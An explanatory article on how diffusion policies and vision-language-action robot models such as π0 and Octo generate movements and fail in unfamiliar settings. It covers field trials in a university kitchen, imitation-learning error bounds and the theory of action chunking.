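# How diffusion policies and robot foundation models behave in unfamiliar physical settings

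## How learned policies turn camera images into robot movement

A visuomotor policy is a learned function from camera images to robot movement. Two widely used families are diffusion policies and robot foundation models. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a short sequence of actions. A robot foundation model is a single policy trained on many tasks, and often on many robots, so that others can reuse it widely. Many of these models also generate actions by diffusion or a closely related method. Engineers value both families because they can handle, to some degree, objects, rooms and robot bodies that were not in their training data, but this also makes it hard to predict what a robot will do in an unfamiliar place.

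*Evaluating π0 in the Wild*, from the GRASP Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, describes more than 300 improvised trials of π0, a robot foundation model from the company Physical Intelligence. Researchers installed a version of the model in a kitchen at the university, on a single arm with one camera at the side and one at the wrist. The model had no training data from that kitchen. In one task the researchers typed "Pour water into the pot", and the robot picked up the pot instead of the water bottle. It was able to find and lift a pot in a cluttered kitchen, but it chose the wrong object. It got the task right in 20% of attempts. The same model opened drawers, handed a toy pineapple to a programmer and picked out a toy fish that blended into the board game beneath it. The trials were informal, with few attempts per task, so the 20% is only a rough indication of how often the model succeeds.

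The safety question is whether anyone could have foreseen what happened with the pot. Answering it requires some knowledge of how a network produces a movement.

### Copying a demonstrator

Most of these policies are trained by imitation learning. A person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), while the robot records its camera images, joint sensor readings and the person's commands at each moment. Each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the weights of a neural network so that, given the recorded images, it outputs commands close to the recorded ones. This training objective doesn't measure whether the robot completes the task.

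A conventional industrial robot follows a written program instead of a learned policy. Physical Intelligence describes such robots as narrow specialists that repeat programmed motions in choreographed settings. The choreography makes them predictable. An engineer wrote each motion and each condition for moving from one to the next, so a safety assessor can read the program and list what the arm may do.

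The model that GRASP Lab researchers tested in a Pennsylvania kitchen takes in images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 colour values per camera. It uses roughly three billion learned weights to turn those values and a typed instruction into movement. An assessor can sample the model's behaviour by running the robot, but cannot work it out by reading the weights. Small changes in input can greatly change what the robot does. With a toy toilet on the table, the researchers found that "Close the toilet" failed every time, with the arm wandering about, while "Close the white lid of the toilet" always worked. The difference presumably reflects which phrasings were common in the training data, so it can't be traced to a line of code as it could in an ordinary program. The researchers discovered it by trying different instructions.

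Engineers can still put programmed limits around a learned policy, such as a maximum speed or force. These limits restrict how the arm moves, but not which object it moves towards.

### A diffusion policy, step by step

*Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) generates robot actions with a technique from image generation, in which a network turns noise into a picture. The policy outputs an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future actions produced all at once, such as the next sixteen positions for the gripper. Here $\mathbf{A}_t$ is the chunk, $\mathbf{O}_t$ is the recent camera images and joint readings, and $t$ is the current moment.

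Training repeats one small exercise many times. The procedure takes a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{A}_t^0$ and the images that went with it. It picks a noise level $k$ at random, draws random noise $\varepsilon^k$ of the size that belongs to that level, and adds the noise to the chunk. The network $\varepsilon_\theta$, whose weights are $\theta$, receives the images, the noisy chunk and the number $k$, and has to estimate the noise. The loss is the mean squared error of that estimate:

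$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}\left(\varepsilon^k,\ \varepsilon_\theta(\mathbf{O}_t,\ \mathbf{A}_t^0 + \varepsilon^k,\ k)\right)$$

A network that can estimate the noise in a chunk can also remove it, and this is how the policy produces new actions. At run time there is no demonstration to start from, so the policy begins with a chunk of pure Gaussian noise, $\mathbf{A}_t^K$, and cleans it $K$ times. Each time, the network looks at the images and the current chunk and estimates the noise that remains. Call that estimate $\hat{\varepsilon}$. The update is then

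$$\mathbf{A}_t^{k-1} = \alpha\left(\mathbf{A}_t^k - \gamma\,\hat{\varepsilon} + \sigma\,\mathbf{z}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{A}_t^k$ is the chunk with $k$ cleaning steps left. The factor $\gamma$ sets how much of the estimated noise each step subtracts. The term $\sigma\,\mathbf{z}$ adds a little fresh noise, where $\mathbf{z}$ holds an independent standard Gaussian draw for every number in the chunk and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the result and is often slightly below 1. A preset schedule fixes $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ for each $k$. After the last step, $\mathbf{A}_t^0$ is a clean chunk, ready to send to the motors.

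This process resembles a ball rolling downhill. Each possible chunk can be assigned an energy $E$, which is low for chunks that resemble what demonstrators did when they faced similar images and high for the rest. The noise estimate approximates the slope of this energy, so subtracting it moves the chunk downhill, while the added noise shifts it slightly at random. Chi and colleagues trained with 100 noise levels. At run time they used a faster sampling method with 10 steps, which took about a tenth of a second on a consumer graphics card.

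The update returns a chunk of actions for any image. If the camera faces an empty corridor, the policy still produces a sequence of arm movements after ten steps. The learned gradient that guides each step is defined everywhere, including where no demonstration shaped it, and the algorithm has no separate branch for images that are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.

The robot carries out only the first part of each predicted chunk. In Chi and colleagues' notation, the policy takes the last $T_o$ steps of observation, predicts $T_p$ steps of action, executes the first $T_a$ of them, then discards the rest and predicts again from new images. A smaller $T_a$ lets the robot react sooner, while a larger one keeps the motion consistent and carries the robot past points where the demonstrators paused. Eight steps worked best on most of their tasks. On their physical robot, which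 received ten predicted commands a second, eight steps would last 0.8 seconds, during which no new image can alter the movement.

A chunk also contains an implicit forecast. Chi and colleagues work through the simplest case, a linear system in which the state $\mathbf{s}$ evolves as $\mathbf{s}_{t+1} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{s}_t + \mathbf{B}\mathbf{a}_t$ plus random disturbance, with a demonstrator who always responds with $\mathbf{a}_t = -\mathbf{K}\mathbf{s}_t$. (In these formulas $\mathbf{A}$, $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{K}$ are fixed matrices, not chunks or step counts.) With that response put in, each step multiplies the state, on average, by the matrix $\mathbf{M} = \mathbf{A} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{K}$. To predict the demonstrator's action $t'$ steps ahead, the best denoiser has to carry the state forward $t'$ times and then apply the response, which gives

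$$-\mathbf{K}\,\mathbf{M}^{t'}\,\mathbf{s}_t$$

and $\mathbf{M}$ contains the matrices for how the world responds to being pushed. A policy that imitates whole chunks must therefore learn some physics of its training setting. If a new table has more friction, the later actions in each chunk rest on a forecast that no longer holds, until replanning corrects it.

The 2023 paper reports that diffusion policy improved success rates by an average of 46.9% over earlier methods, across 15 tasks from four benchmarks. This figure seems to be relative rather than in percentage points, since the paper counts a rise from 71% to 94% on one block-pushing test as a 32% improvement. When a real robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target, the diffusion policy succeeded in 95% of rollouts (complete attempts at a task), against 20% and 0% for the two older methods. These results were strong evidence that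 diffusion copies demonstrations better than its predecessors did, but they didn't show how well it would work in a new kitchen, because the test rollouts mostly varied the starting positions of the same objects in the same scene.

One further episode came closer to novel behaviour. The researchers waved a hand in front of the camera for three seconds, and the robot jittered but stayed on course. They also moved the block after the robot had finished with it and was heading to its parking zone. The robot turned round and pushed the block back, which no demonstration had shown. Chi and colleagues conclude that the policy "may be able to" produce novel behaviour in response to unseen observations, which seems about as strong a claim as a single episode can support.

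### The obstacle that an average hits

The usual argument for going to all this trouble concerns an obstacle. Suppose something stands straight ahead of the robot, and half the demonstrators steered round it to the left and half to the right. Write left as $-1$ and right as $+1$. An older kind of policy that outputs a single action $a$ and minimises squared error against the demonstrations faces the loss

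$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $a = 0$. The policy drives into the obstacle, a thing that no demonstrator did.

A diffusion policy also minimises squared error, but it avoids the same problem because it computes a different average at every step. Suppose the current noisy action $x$ is a demonstrated action plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best estimate of the clean action is then the average of the demonstrated actions that could have produced $x$, weighted by how likely each is. For the two-sided example, this average is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. Early on, with $\sigma = 3$ and $x = 2$, the estimate is 0.22, close to the centre. Later, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $x = 0.4$, it is 0.92, well to the right. A small random lean in the starting noise therefore grows until the policy settles on one side, and the robot passes on that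 side. Because the policy generates the chunk as a whole, it also keeps to one route for the length of the chunk, whereas a policy that sampled each action separately might switch back and forth between the two.

That is the textbook account, and recent work qualifies it in two ways.

In practice the sampler may pick nearly the same side every time. Chi and colleagues reported that their policy was equally likely to approach the T-shaped block from the left or the right. But on a version of that task, *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found that a standard diffusion policy took the less common route in only 2.40% of rollouts, and that it favored one route more strongly as training went on. Changing how noise was assigned to demonstrations raised the share to 35%. On two harder tasks with four demonstrated strategies each, the standard policy lost some strategies entirely. Restoring them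 lowered the success rate from 100% to 93% on placing a shoe and from 87% to 73% on rotating an object with a QR code. The collapse makes a policy more predictable in a familiar scene, but the policy may lack an alternative when something blocks its usual route.

Diffusion may also work for a different reason than the obstacle example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) compared diffusion and flow policies with simpler ones on common imitation benchmarks. It concluded that the advantage came from computing the action in several steps, not from representing several ways of doing a task, provided that training supervised the intermediate steps and included a suitable amount of randomness. A stripped-down policy with two regression steps essentially matched the full flow policies. If that is right, the obstacle example still shows why a plain average can be dangerous, but it explains little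 of the measured improvement. The example also does not show that a sampler can handle new obstacles. The policy can go left or right because demonstrators went both ways, and the training loss does not cover obstacles that none of them met.

### How robot foundation models output actions

A robot foundation model must handle many tasks, so it needs an input that specifies which one to perform. To build a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers start with a vision-language model, a network trained on web data that can answer questions about pictures, and extend it to output robot actions. The extended model can output actions as discrete tokens or generate them with a diffusion head or a flow-matching expert.

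In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) represented robot actions as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. They divided each continuous dimension of movement into 256 equal bins and wrote an action as eight whole numbers: one to signal the end of the task, three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one for how far the gripper opens. They trained the model to output these numbers when asked what the robot should do, while still training it on ordinary questions about web images. The advantage is that the same weights hold the model's knowledge of words and pictures and its control of the arm. RT-2 applied some of this knowledge to new objects and commands, though Brohan and colleagues state that its motions stayed within the range of the robot data. The approach was slow, with the 55-billion-parameter version producing one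 to three actions a second.

When the model meets an unfamiliar object, it cannot output words to report that it does not recognise it, because the software restricts it to valid action tokens during robot control. It can output the end-of-task signal, but in training that signal marked success. A token model also assigns a probability to every bin, and the software has to choose one. The π0 version in the Pennsylvania kitchen, which also output tokens, used the most probable one. When the researchers told the robot to open a drawer, it gripped the handle and stopped. They suggested that most training images of a hand on a handle come from moments when the demonstrator had paused, so the most likely action was to do nothing. They did not test this, but it is consistent with the remedy proposed by Physical Intelligence's engineers, which was to occasionally sample less likely actions.

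Octo, an open-source robot foundation model, still uses diffusion. Ghosh, Walke and colleagues (2024) trained its transformer, the network type behind language models, on about 800,000 recorded robot episodes from 25 datasets. The transformer takes in camera images and either an instruction or a picture of the goal, and condenses them into a summary vector $e$. A small diffusion head then runs the update given above, with $e$ in place of the raw observation. Only this head runs repeatedly, while the large network runs once per chunk, which reduces computation. In the team's own comparison, the diffusion head did better than a head that predicts a single average action or one that uses discrete bins. The transformer has at most 93 million parameters and did not begin as a vision-language model, so Octo has much less knowledge about the world than RT-2.

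The π0 family joins the two ideas. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and attached an "action expert" of 300 million, a smaller set of weights that handles only joint readings and actions. The expert uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that usually needs fewer steps. In training, the procedure mixes a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{A}_t$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in a proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

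$$\mathbf{A}_t^\tau = \tau \mathbf{A}_t + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network $\mathbf{v}_\theta$ sees the mixture and the observation $\mathbf{o}_t$ and learns to output the velocity that leads from the noise to the actions, which is $\mathbf{A}_t - \epsilon$. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, but its own update rule needs it this way round.) At run time the policy starts at $\tau = 0$ with a chunk $\mathbf{x}$ of pure noise. It moves $\mathbf{x}$ a short way along the predicted velocity, raises $\tau$ by the step size $\delta$, and repeats until $\tau = 1$:

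$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \delta\,\mathbf{v}_\theta(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{o}_t)$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, there are ten steps. If the network predicted the velocity exactly, these steps would add up to $\mathbf{A}_t - \epsilon$ and end at the demonstrated chunk. Each chunk holds 50 actions, and the design can control a robot at up to 50 actions a second, which is fast enough to fold laundry.

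Later models in the family keep this layout. *π0.5* (2025) describes a successor model in which information passes only from the vision-language part to the action expert. The part of the network best at processing language therefore cannot access the movement being generated or compare it with the instruction. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) pairs a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter action expert. Its robots run at 50 steps a second and execute 15 or 25 steps of each 50-step chunk (0.3 or 0.5 seconds) before switching to a new one.

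Ai and colleagues also ran into the obstacle problem at scale. They write that when training data mixes fast and slow, careful and sloppy ways of doing a task, naive training produces a model that averages them and performs poorly, even though its output method is meant to keep such alternatives separate. They therefore labeled each training episode with its speed, its quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and whether it contained a mistake. At run time, they prompted the model for quality 5 with no mistakes. In their laundry experiments, adding lower-quality data helped a model that had these labels and could harm one without them.

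*Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026) proposes starting the flow from the robot's recently executed actions instead of random noise, partly because existing designs take a lot of compute to train and are slow to run. The design of the output stage considerably affects speed and smoothness, but none of the three designs, as their developers describe them, checks whether the scene resembles anything in the training data.

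### What can be unfamiliar

A setting can be new in very different ways, and a policy may cope with one and fail at another. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) starts from a base task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and sorts perturbations (deliberate changes made to test a policy) by what they affect. A perturbation is visual if it changes the starting images, semantic if it changes the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A perturbation can be more than one of these. The taxonomy has 22 separate axes, but six broader kinds are enough for most purposes.

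| Kind of novelty | Example | Does the correct movement change? |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Different lighting, table colour, background objects or camera angle | No |
| Object position | The carrot lies somewhere else | Yes |
| Object type | A zucchini replaces the carrot | Usually |
| Instruction | New wording, or the name of another object in the scene | Not for a rewording; yes for another object |
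| Task | "Rotate the bottle" where the training data only had "pick up the bottle" | Yes |
| Embodiment | A different arm, gripper or hand | Yes |

The last column matters for interpreting test results. When only the appearance changes, a policy can still succeed by repeating a memorised movement, so success is little evidence that it adapts. When the position changes, repeating that movement fails unless the shift is small. Changes to instructions are harder to handle because a rewording should leave the movement the same, while a different noun may require reaching for the other end of the table, and the two can differ by a single word.

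The table does not cover weight, friction or fragility. Gao and colleagues class changes in these properties as hidden, because they alter the right behaviour without altering the image. A policy that uses only camera images cannot detect such changes before the robot touches the object.

Gao and colleagues test perturbations that change only one thing at a time, so they can identify what caused a failure. In real settings, several things usually change at once. The Pennsylvania kitchen had new lighting, new objects and new positions, and the failure with the pot could have come from any of these or from the wording of the instruction. With the largest models, it is also hard to establish whether a task is new. Researchers call an attempt zero-shot when the training data contained no examples of that task, or none of that task on that robot. But Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset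 is so varied in scenes and behaviours that it may include related skills under another label or as an incidental part of another task.

### What can go wrong, and what counts as harm

A rollout in an unfamiliar setting can simply succeed. When it does not, it matters a great deal how it fails.

Sometimes the robot visibly stalls, as when the arm stopped with its gripper on the drawer handle. In the GRASP Lab trials, the robot also froze in all four attempts when the researchers covered the wrist camera. The software could cause a stall too, because the model occasionally produced a token sequence of the wrong length and the robot, by default, then did not move. A stall is not always as safe as it looks, and the researchers warn against shutting down the model's server during one because the arm may go on moving before the server restarts.

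In a clumsy failure, the robot attempts the right action but does it badly. When asked to put a plastic bottle into a bowl, the robot in the kitchen didn't lift the bottle high enough and knocked it into the bowl's side, and instructions to lift higher did not help. Chi and colleagues saw a version of this when their diffusion policy unrolled a mat. After missing a grasp, it sometimes kept repeating the same motion, which could count as either clumsiness or stalling.

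The pot is a different kind of failure, in which the robot smoothly performs an action that would have been correct under a different instruction. Similarly, when the instruction was a string of nonsense letters, the robot reliably picked up a marker pen. The researchers suggest this is because marker pens make up 16.67% of the objects in the dataset used to adapt that model to its arm. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls such cases "counterfactual failures" and attributes them to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that matched the right action in training but does not determine it. If every demonstration in a scene showed the same task, a network can predict the action from the scene alone and fit the data without using the instruction. Ai and colleagues describe a similar problem in models trained on such data, and built tests for π0.7 that reverse the usual order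 of a task, such as moving food from the microwave to the fridge.

Researchers disagree about how far these policies ignore language. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found that altered instructions made the robot switch to another behaviour from its training data, though not the one requested. In one test, the robot chose the wrong object but tracked it when it moved, so it was still using vision to guide its movement. The paper distinguishes this kind of error from unstructured collapse, where the motion matches no particular behaviour, but it also records hybrids of two learned behaviours, so the categories are not always distinct. Whether the policy ignores the instruction or retrieves the wrong behaviour, a supervisor who watches only for jerky or hesitant motion would miss the error.

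None of these outcomes measures physical harm. In Gao and colleagues' formal definition, a success function maps an entire rollout to 0 or 1 depending on whether the robot completed the task. The scoring rules for π0.7 are finer-grained but still mostly measure progress. Driving through a self-closing door earns up to three points, one of them for not bumping the doorway, so a robot that hits the frame can still score two. Assembling a cardboard box counts as a success if there is no "major damage" to the box.

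A robot can fail a task safely or complete it unsafely. A robot that freezes with a pineapple in mid-air has failed but probably hurt nobody. When the Pennsylvania researchers asked the robot to touch the index finger of an outstretched hand, it touched the correct finger but pressed too hard, which a yes-or-no score would still record as a success. The model received no touch data, and the set-up had no safety constraints. The researchers report that the gripper sometimes struck or closed on a user's hand by accident.

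## What theory predicts when a robot leaves its training data

Even on a familiar task in a familiar setting, a robot can leave its training data by making a small mistake that leads to a camera image absent from the demonstrations. Most imitation learning theory concerns this kind of drift. Much less of it covers robots that start somewhere unfamiliar, and the most useful results for that case come from the mathematics of diffusion models.

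### How one mistake leads to more

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples. A robot breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which images it receives next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much harm this can do. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator with average probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the demonstrator visits. Then

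$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the demonstrator's.

Until its first mistake, the policy stays in states that the demonstrator visits, so the chance that it slips at some point is at most $T\epsilon$. After that, nothing limits its behaviour, and it may incur the full cost at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Multiplying the two gives the $T^2\epsilon$ bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that this bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the task length.

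For a task of 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, $T^2\epsilon$ is 400. The total cost cannot exceed 200, so the bound guarantees nothing. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this cap in the bound. The error rate would have to fall to 0.01% to lower the bound on extra cost to 4.

The worst case is better when mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a demonstrator who took over right after any mistake would lose at most $u$ compared with never having made it. Ross and colleagues show that the policy then loses at most $uT\epsilon$ more than the demonstrator, which for $u = 5$ and the same 200 steps is 10. But here $\epsilon$ must be the error rate in the states the policy itself reaches, which ordinary demonstrations do not measure. Their algorithm, DAgger, measures it by letting the policy act, having an expert give the right action for each state it reached, retraining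 on all the data collected so far, and repeating. On a physical robot, this requires letting the mistakes happen and having an expert available to label them.

### Why continuous actions are harder

These bounds count a mistake whenever the policy's action differs from the demonstrator's. That works for a video game with a few buttons, but a gripper position is a continuous number, so outputting 10.01 cm where the demonstrator went to 10 cm counts as a mistake. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a case where the average distance from the right action shrinks as $1/n$ with $n$ training samples, while the probability of not matching it exactly stays at 1. With $\epsilon = 1$, the classic bound guarantees nothing. A useful theory has to measure how far off the action is and how much the physical system magnifies the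 difference.

Their main result concerns systems that look harmless. If two copies of such a system start slightly apart and receive the same commands, the gap between them fades exponentially, and the same holds when the demonstrator is in control. Even so, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks on which any learner that returns a "simple" policy has, in the worst case, an execution error of at least

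$$C\,\min\{1.05^{H}\,\epsilon_n,\ c\}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\epsilon_n$ is roughly the imitation error that a good learner can reach from $n$ demonstrations, and $C$ and $c$ do not depend on $H$. A simple policy responds smoothly to the current state alone, and either has no randomness or has the same randomness everywhere. Over 200 steps, the factor $1.05^H$ is about 17,000.

The cause is that demonstrations do not reveal how the world responds away from the demonstrated path. A one-dimensional sketch shows the problem. Let $x_t$ be the robot's deviation from the path and $u_t$ its correction, with

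$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,\xi\,x_t + u_t$$

where $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The demonstrator never leaves $x = 0$, so the recordings look identical in both cases. A policy that applies $u_t = -1.2\,x_t$ removes any deviation in one step if $\xi = +1$. If $\xi = -1$, the same correction multiplies the deviation by $-2.4$ at every step. No fixed linear correction keeps the growth below 1.2 per step in both cases. This sketch is unstable when left alone, which makes it easier than the real proof. The proof uses two-dimensional systems that settle down by themselves, and shows that any smooth policy matching the demonstrations must destabilise one of them.

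This is a worst case, and nobody has shown that real settings such as a kitchen counter resemble it. But it does show that a stable robot and a competent demonstrator are not enough to rule out exponential error growth. More demonstrations shrink $\epsilon_n$ but don't change the growth factor. For systems that are unstable without active control, the factor worsens to $2^H$ for every method that learns from demonstrations alone, including methods with memory or randomness, provided the state has enough dimensions. Plain imitation avoids the exponential factor if the demonstrations spread out enough around the path and the demonstrator corrects deviations.

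Diffusion policies fall outside the "simple" class because their randomness depends on the state. Policies that output chunks of actions also fall outside it. Simchowitz and colleagues tried both on their hard system in simulation. Plain imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions drifted less still. The demonstrator used only one strategy, so this result fits the conclusion of *Much Ado About Noising* that diffusion's advantage does not depend on demonstrators using several. Yet random commands beat every learned policy, because the system settles by itself. As the plain imitation policy trained, its error in rollouts rose while its loss on held-out demonstrations fell, so a developer watching only the loss would have thought it was improving.

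### Whether action chunks help

The simplest argument for chunks is that they leave fewer decisions to get wrong. If each decision independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one error in 200 decisions is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or 87%. Grouping the same movement into chunks of eight actions reduces it to 25 decisions, and the probability falls to $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%.

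This assumes that a chunk of eight actions is no more likely to contain an error than a single action. If each action in the chunk carries its own 1% risk, a chunk is wrong 7.7% of the time and the total returns to 87%. It is more certain that chunking delays the robot's reactions. Eight actions last 0.8 seconds on Chi and colleagues' robot, and in that time a hand moving at half a metre a second travels 40 cm without affecting the robot's movement.

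*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chunking helps because the policy makes fewer decisions. It compares chunking with a delayed policy, which makes a new decision at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 simulated manipulation tasks, a policy that chose one action at a time from the latest image succeeded in 68.9% of attempts, a chunked policy in 89.2% and a delayed policy in 94.0%. The delayed policy made as many decisions as the one-action policy, so making fewer decisions cannot be the main reason chunking helps on these tasks.

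Old images help partly because the robot had accumulated less error when the camera took them. Pauses in the demonstrations are another reason. In one simulated task, demonstrators stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle. A policy that receives only the current image cannot tell how long it has already waited, and its prediction error jumped at that point. The GRASP Lab researchers suspected a similar problem when their robot gripped a drawer handle and stayed there.

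Delay explains only part of the advantage of chunking. When the task was to hang up a tool, which requires precision, the one-step policy succeeded 28.0% of the time, the delayed policy 51.6% and the chunked policy 75.2%. Picking the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's success rate to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy behaves like an ensemble of predictors, each using an image of a different age, whose errors partly cancel.

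They also prove bounds for smooth, deterministic systems. One-step imitation can magnify its error by a factor on the order of $2^H$, while chunked and delayed policies both stay within the order of $(k+1)^{H/k}$ for a chunk or delay of $k$ steps. With $H = 200$ and $k = 8$, the factor falls from about $10^{60}$ to about $10^{24}$, which is still too large to be a useful guarantee. For robots that receive absolute positions as commands, the factors are closer to $H^2$ and $H^2/k$, or 40,000 and 5,000. Acting on an old image also works only while the scene develops as it did in the demonstrations. When a person reaches in, the delay only slows the robot's reaction.

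Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found that chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback from the policy. While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to its own errors, and the system's natural damping shrinks the deviation before the next decision. If the executed chunk is long enough, the total error is at most a constant times the imitation error, however long the task. The required length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The benefit comes from executing the chunk, so a policy that predicts eight actions and carries out only one does not get this guarantee.

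An arm under position control plausibly satisfies the condition, because a low-level controller pulls the gripper towards each commanded position and a small starting error fades. When Zhang and colleagues tried chunking on a simulated running robot that lacked such a controller, performance collapsed. The controller does not stabilize the objects around the arm, however. A glass that has tipped past its balance point falls even if the gripper returns to the right place.

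In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested the condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to the first action of a recorded sequence, replayed the rest unchanged, and checked whether the resulting deviation at least doubled, at least halved, or did neither. Deviations reliably halved in no more than 6.8% of states in any task. Over 24 steps, most did neither, and between 3% and 31% doubled. Deviations rise quickly at first and then level off, so over the first eight steps alone, between 40% and 85% were growing at a rate that would double them. Letting the policy replan at every step seldom made growing deviations shrink.

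These measurements make it hard to assume that the theorem's condition holds throughout a real task, particularly near contact. They do not refute the theorem itself, which is conditional and allows for damping too slow for this method to detect. Goyal plausibly attributes the small benefit of replanning to imitation learning, which fits the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrator's states and puts few constraints on what the policy does once it has drifted from those states.

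One remedy, from Zhang and colleagues, is to add random disturbances to the commands while the demonstrator works, record the action the demonstrator intended, and mix these recordings with clean ones. The data then include the demonstrator's corrections, and the total error grows at most in proportion to task length, even in systems that are unstable when left alone. The proof assumes that the physics changes smoothly, which fits poorly when a gripper touches a table. It also covers only deviations near the demonstrated path, so disturbed recordings from one kitchen give the policy little information about another.

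### What a perfect denoiser would do

The results so far bound the size of an error but do not describe the robot's movement. Theory can be more specific for a diffusion policy because its training loss has an exact best solution.

Take one camera image, and suppose the dataset contains the chunks $\mathbf{a}_1, \dots, \mathbf{a}_N$ for it, all equally common. Training adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to one of them, which produces $\mathbf{x}$, and the network has to recover the clean chunk. (Estimating the noise is the same problem, because the noise is the difference between the two.) By Bayes' rule, the probability that $\mathbf{x}$ came from chunk $i$ is

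$$w_i(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\exp\left(-\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2\right)}$$

An output $\mathbf{D}$ therefore has the expected squared error $\sum_i w_i \|\mathbf{D}-\mathbf{a}_i\|^2$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\mathbf{D}$ to zero gives $\sum_i w_i(\mathbf{D} - \mathbf{a}_i) = 0$, and since the weights sum to 1,

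$$\mathbf{D}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The ideal denoiser outputs a weighted average of the action chunks in its training data. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026) gives the general form of this result for robot actions, in which the best denoiser returns the expected clean chunk given the noisy chunk and the observation.

With the two actions of the obstacle example, $-1$ and $+1$, the ratio of the weights is $e^{2x/\sigma^2}$, which gives the formula $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. For a noisy action of $x = 0.3$ at $\sigma = 1$, the weights are 0.65 for right and 0.35 for left, and the output is 0.29, still well between the two actions. At $\sigma = 0.3$, the weight on right is 0.999 and the output is 0.997. The output changes even though $x$ is the same, because the noise is now too small for an action at $0.3$ to have plausibly started from $-1$.

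A diffusion model that minimised its loss perfectly could only reproduce its training data. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the feedback that causes this. As a sample moves closer to one training example, that example receives more weight, so the next denoising step pulls the sample towards it more strongly, until the sample matches that example.

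The conclusion is stronger for a robot because two camera images are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so in practice each recorded image comes with a single chunk. With $N = 1$, the only weight is 1, and the ideal denoiser returns the recorded chunk whatever the noise. The training loss has no term for an image outside the dataset, so the ideal denoiser is undefined there. What a trained policy does with such an image depends on how its network generalizes from the recorded ones.

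### Why a real network departs from the ideal

Image generators produce pictures that are not in their training data. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to two limits on what a convolutional network can compute. It updates each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it applies the same computation everywhere in the picture. They derived the best denoiser that obeys these two restrictions. Its output is still a weighted average of training data, but each patch has its own weights. One corner of the picture can match one training image while the next region matches another, producing a mosaic that is not in the training data. If four patches each came independently from one of two training images, 16 pictures would be possible, and only two would be copies.

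The theory predicts individual pictures well. For purely convolutional networks on four image datasets, the median $r^2$ between predicted and actual outputs was between 0.94 and 0.96. For networks with self-attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other, it was about 0.77 on one of those datasets. The theory also explains the familiar defect of figures with the wrong number of limbs. Late in the process, each patch depends only on a small neighbourhood, so arms already present elsewhere in the picture cannot affect it.

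One version of the original diffusion policy applies convolutions along the time sequence of actions in a chunk, so it might join the reach from one demonstration to the lift from another. The result could be useful generalisation, or a movement that doesn't suit the task even though each fragment comes from a competent demonstrator, much as image models sometimes draw a person with an extra arm. This is an extrapolation, since Kamb and Ganguli studied only images, and it is less certain for the π0 family, whose action expert relies on attention.

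Training time also affects whether a diffusion model memorises its data. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that a model large enough to memorise its training examples first learns to generate good new samples and only later begins to reproduce those examples. Stopping training between these two points gives a model that generalises. A model with enough data for its size never begins to memorise.

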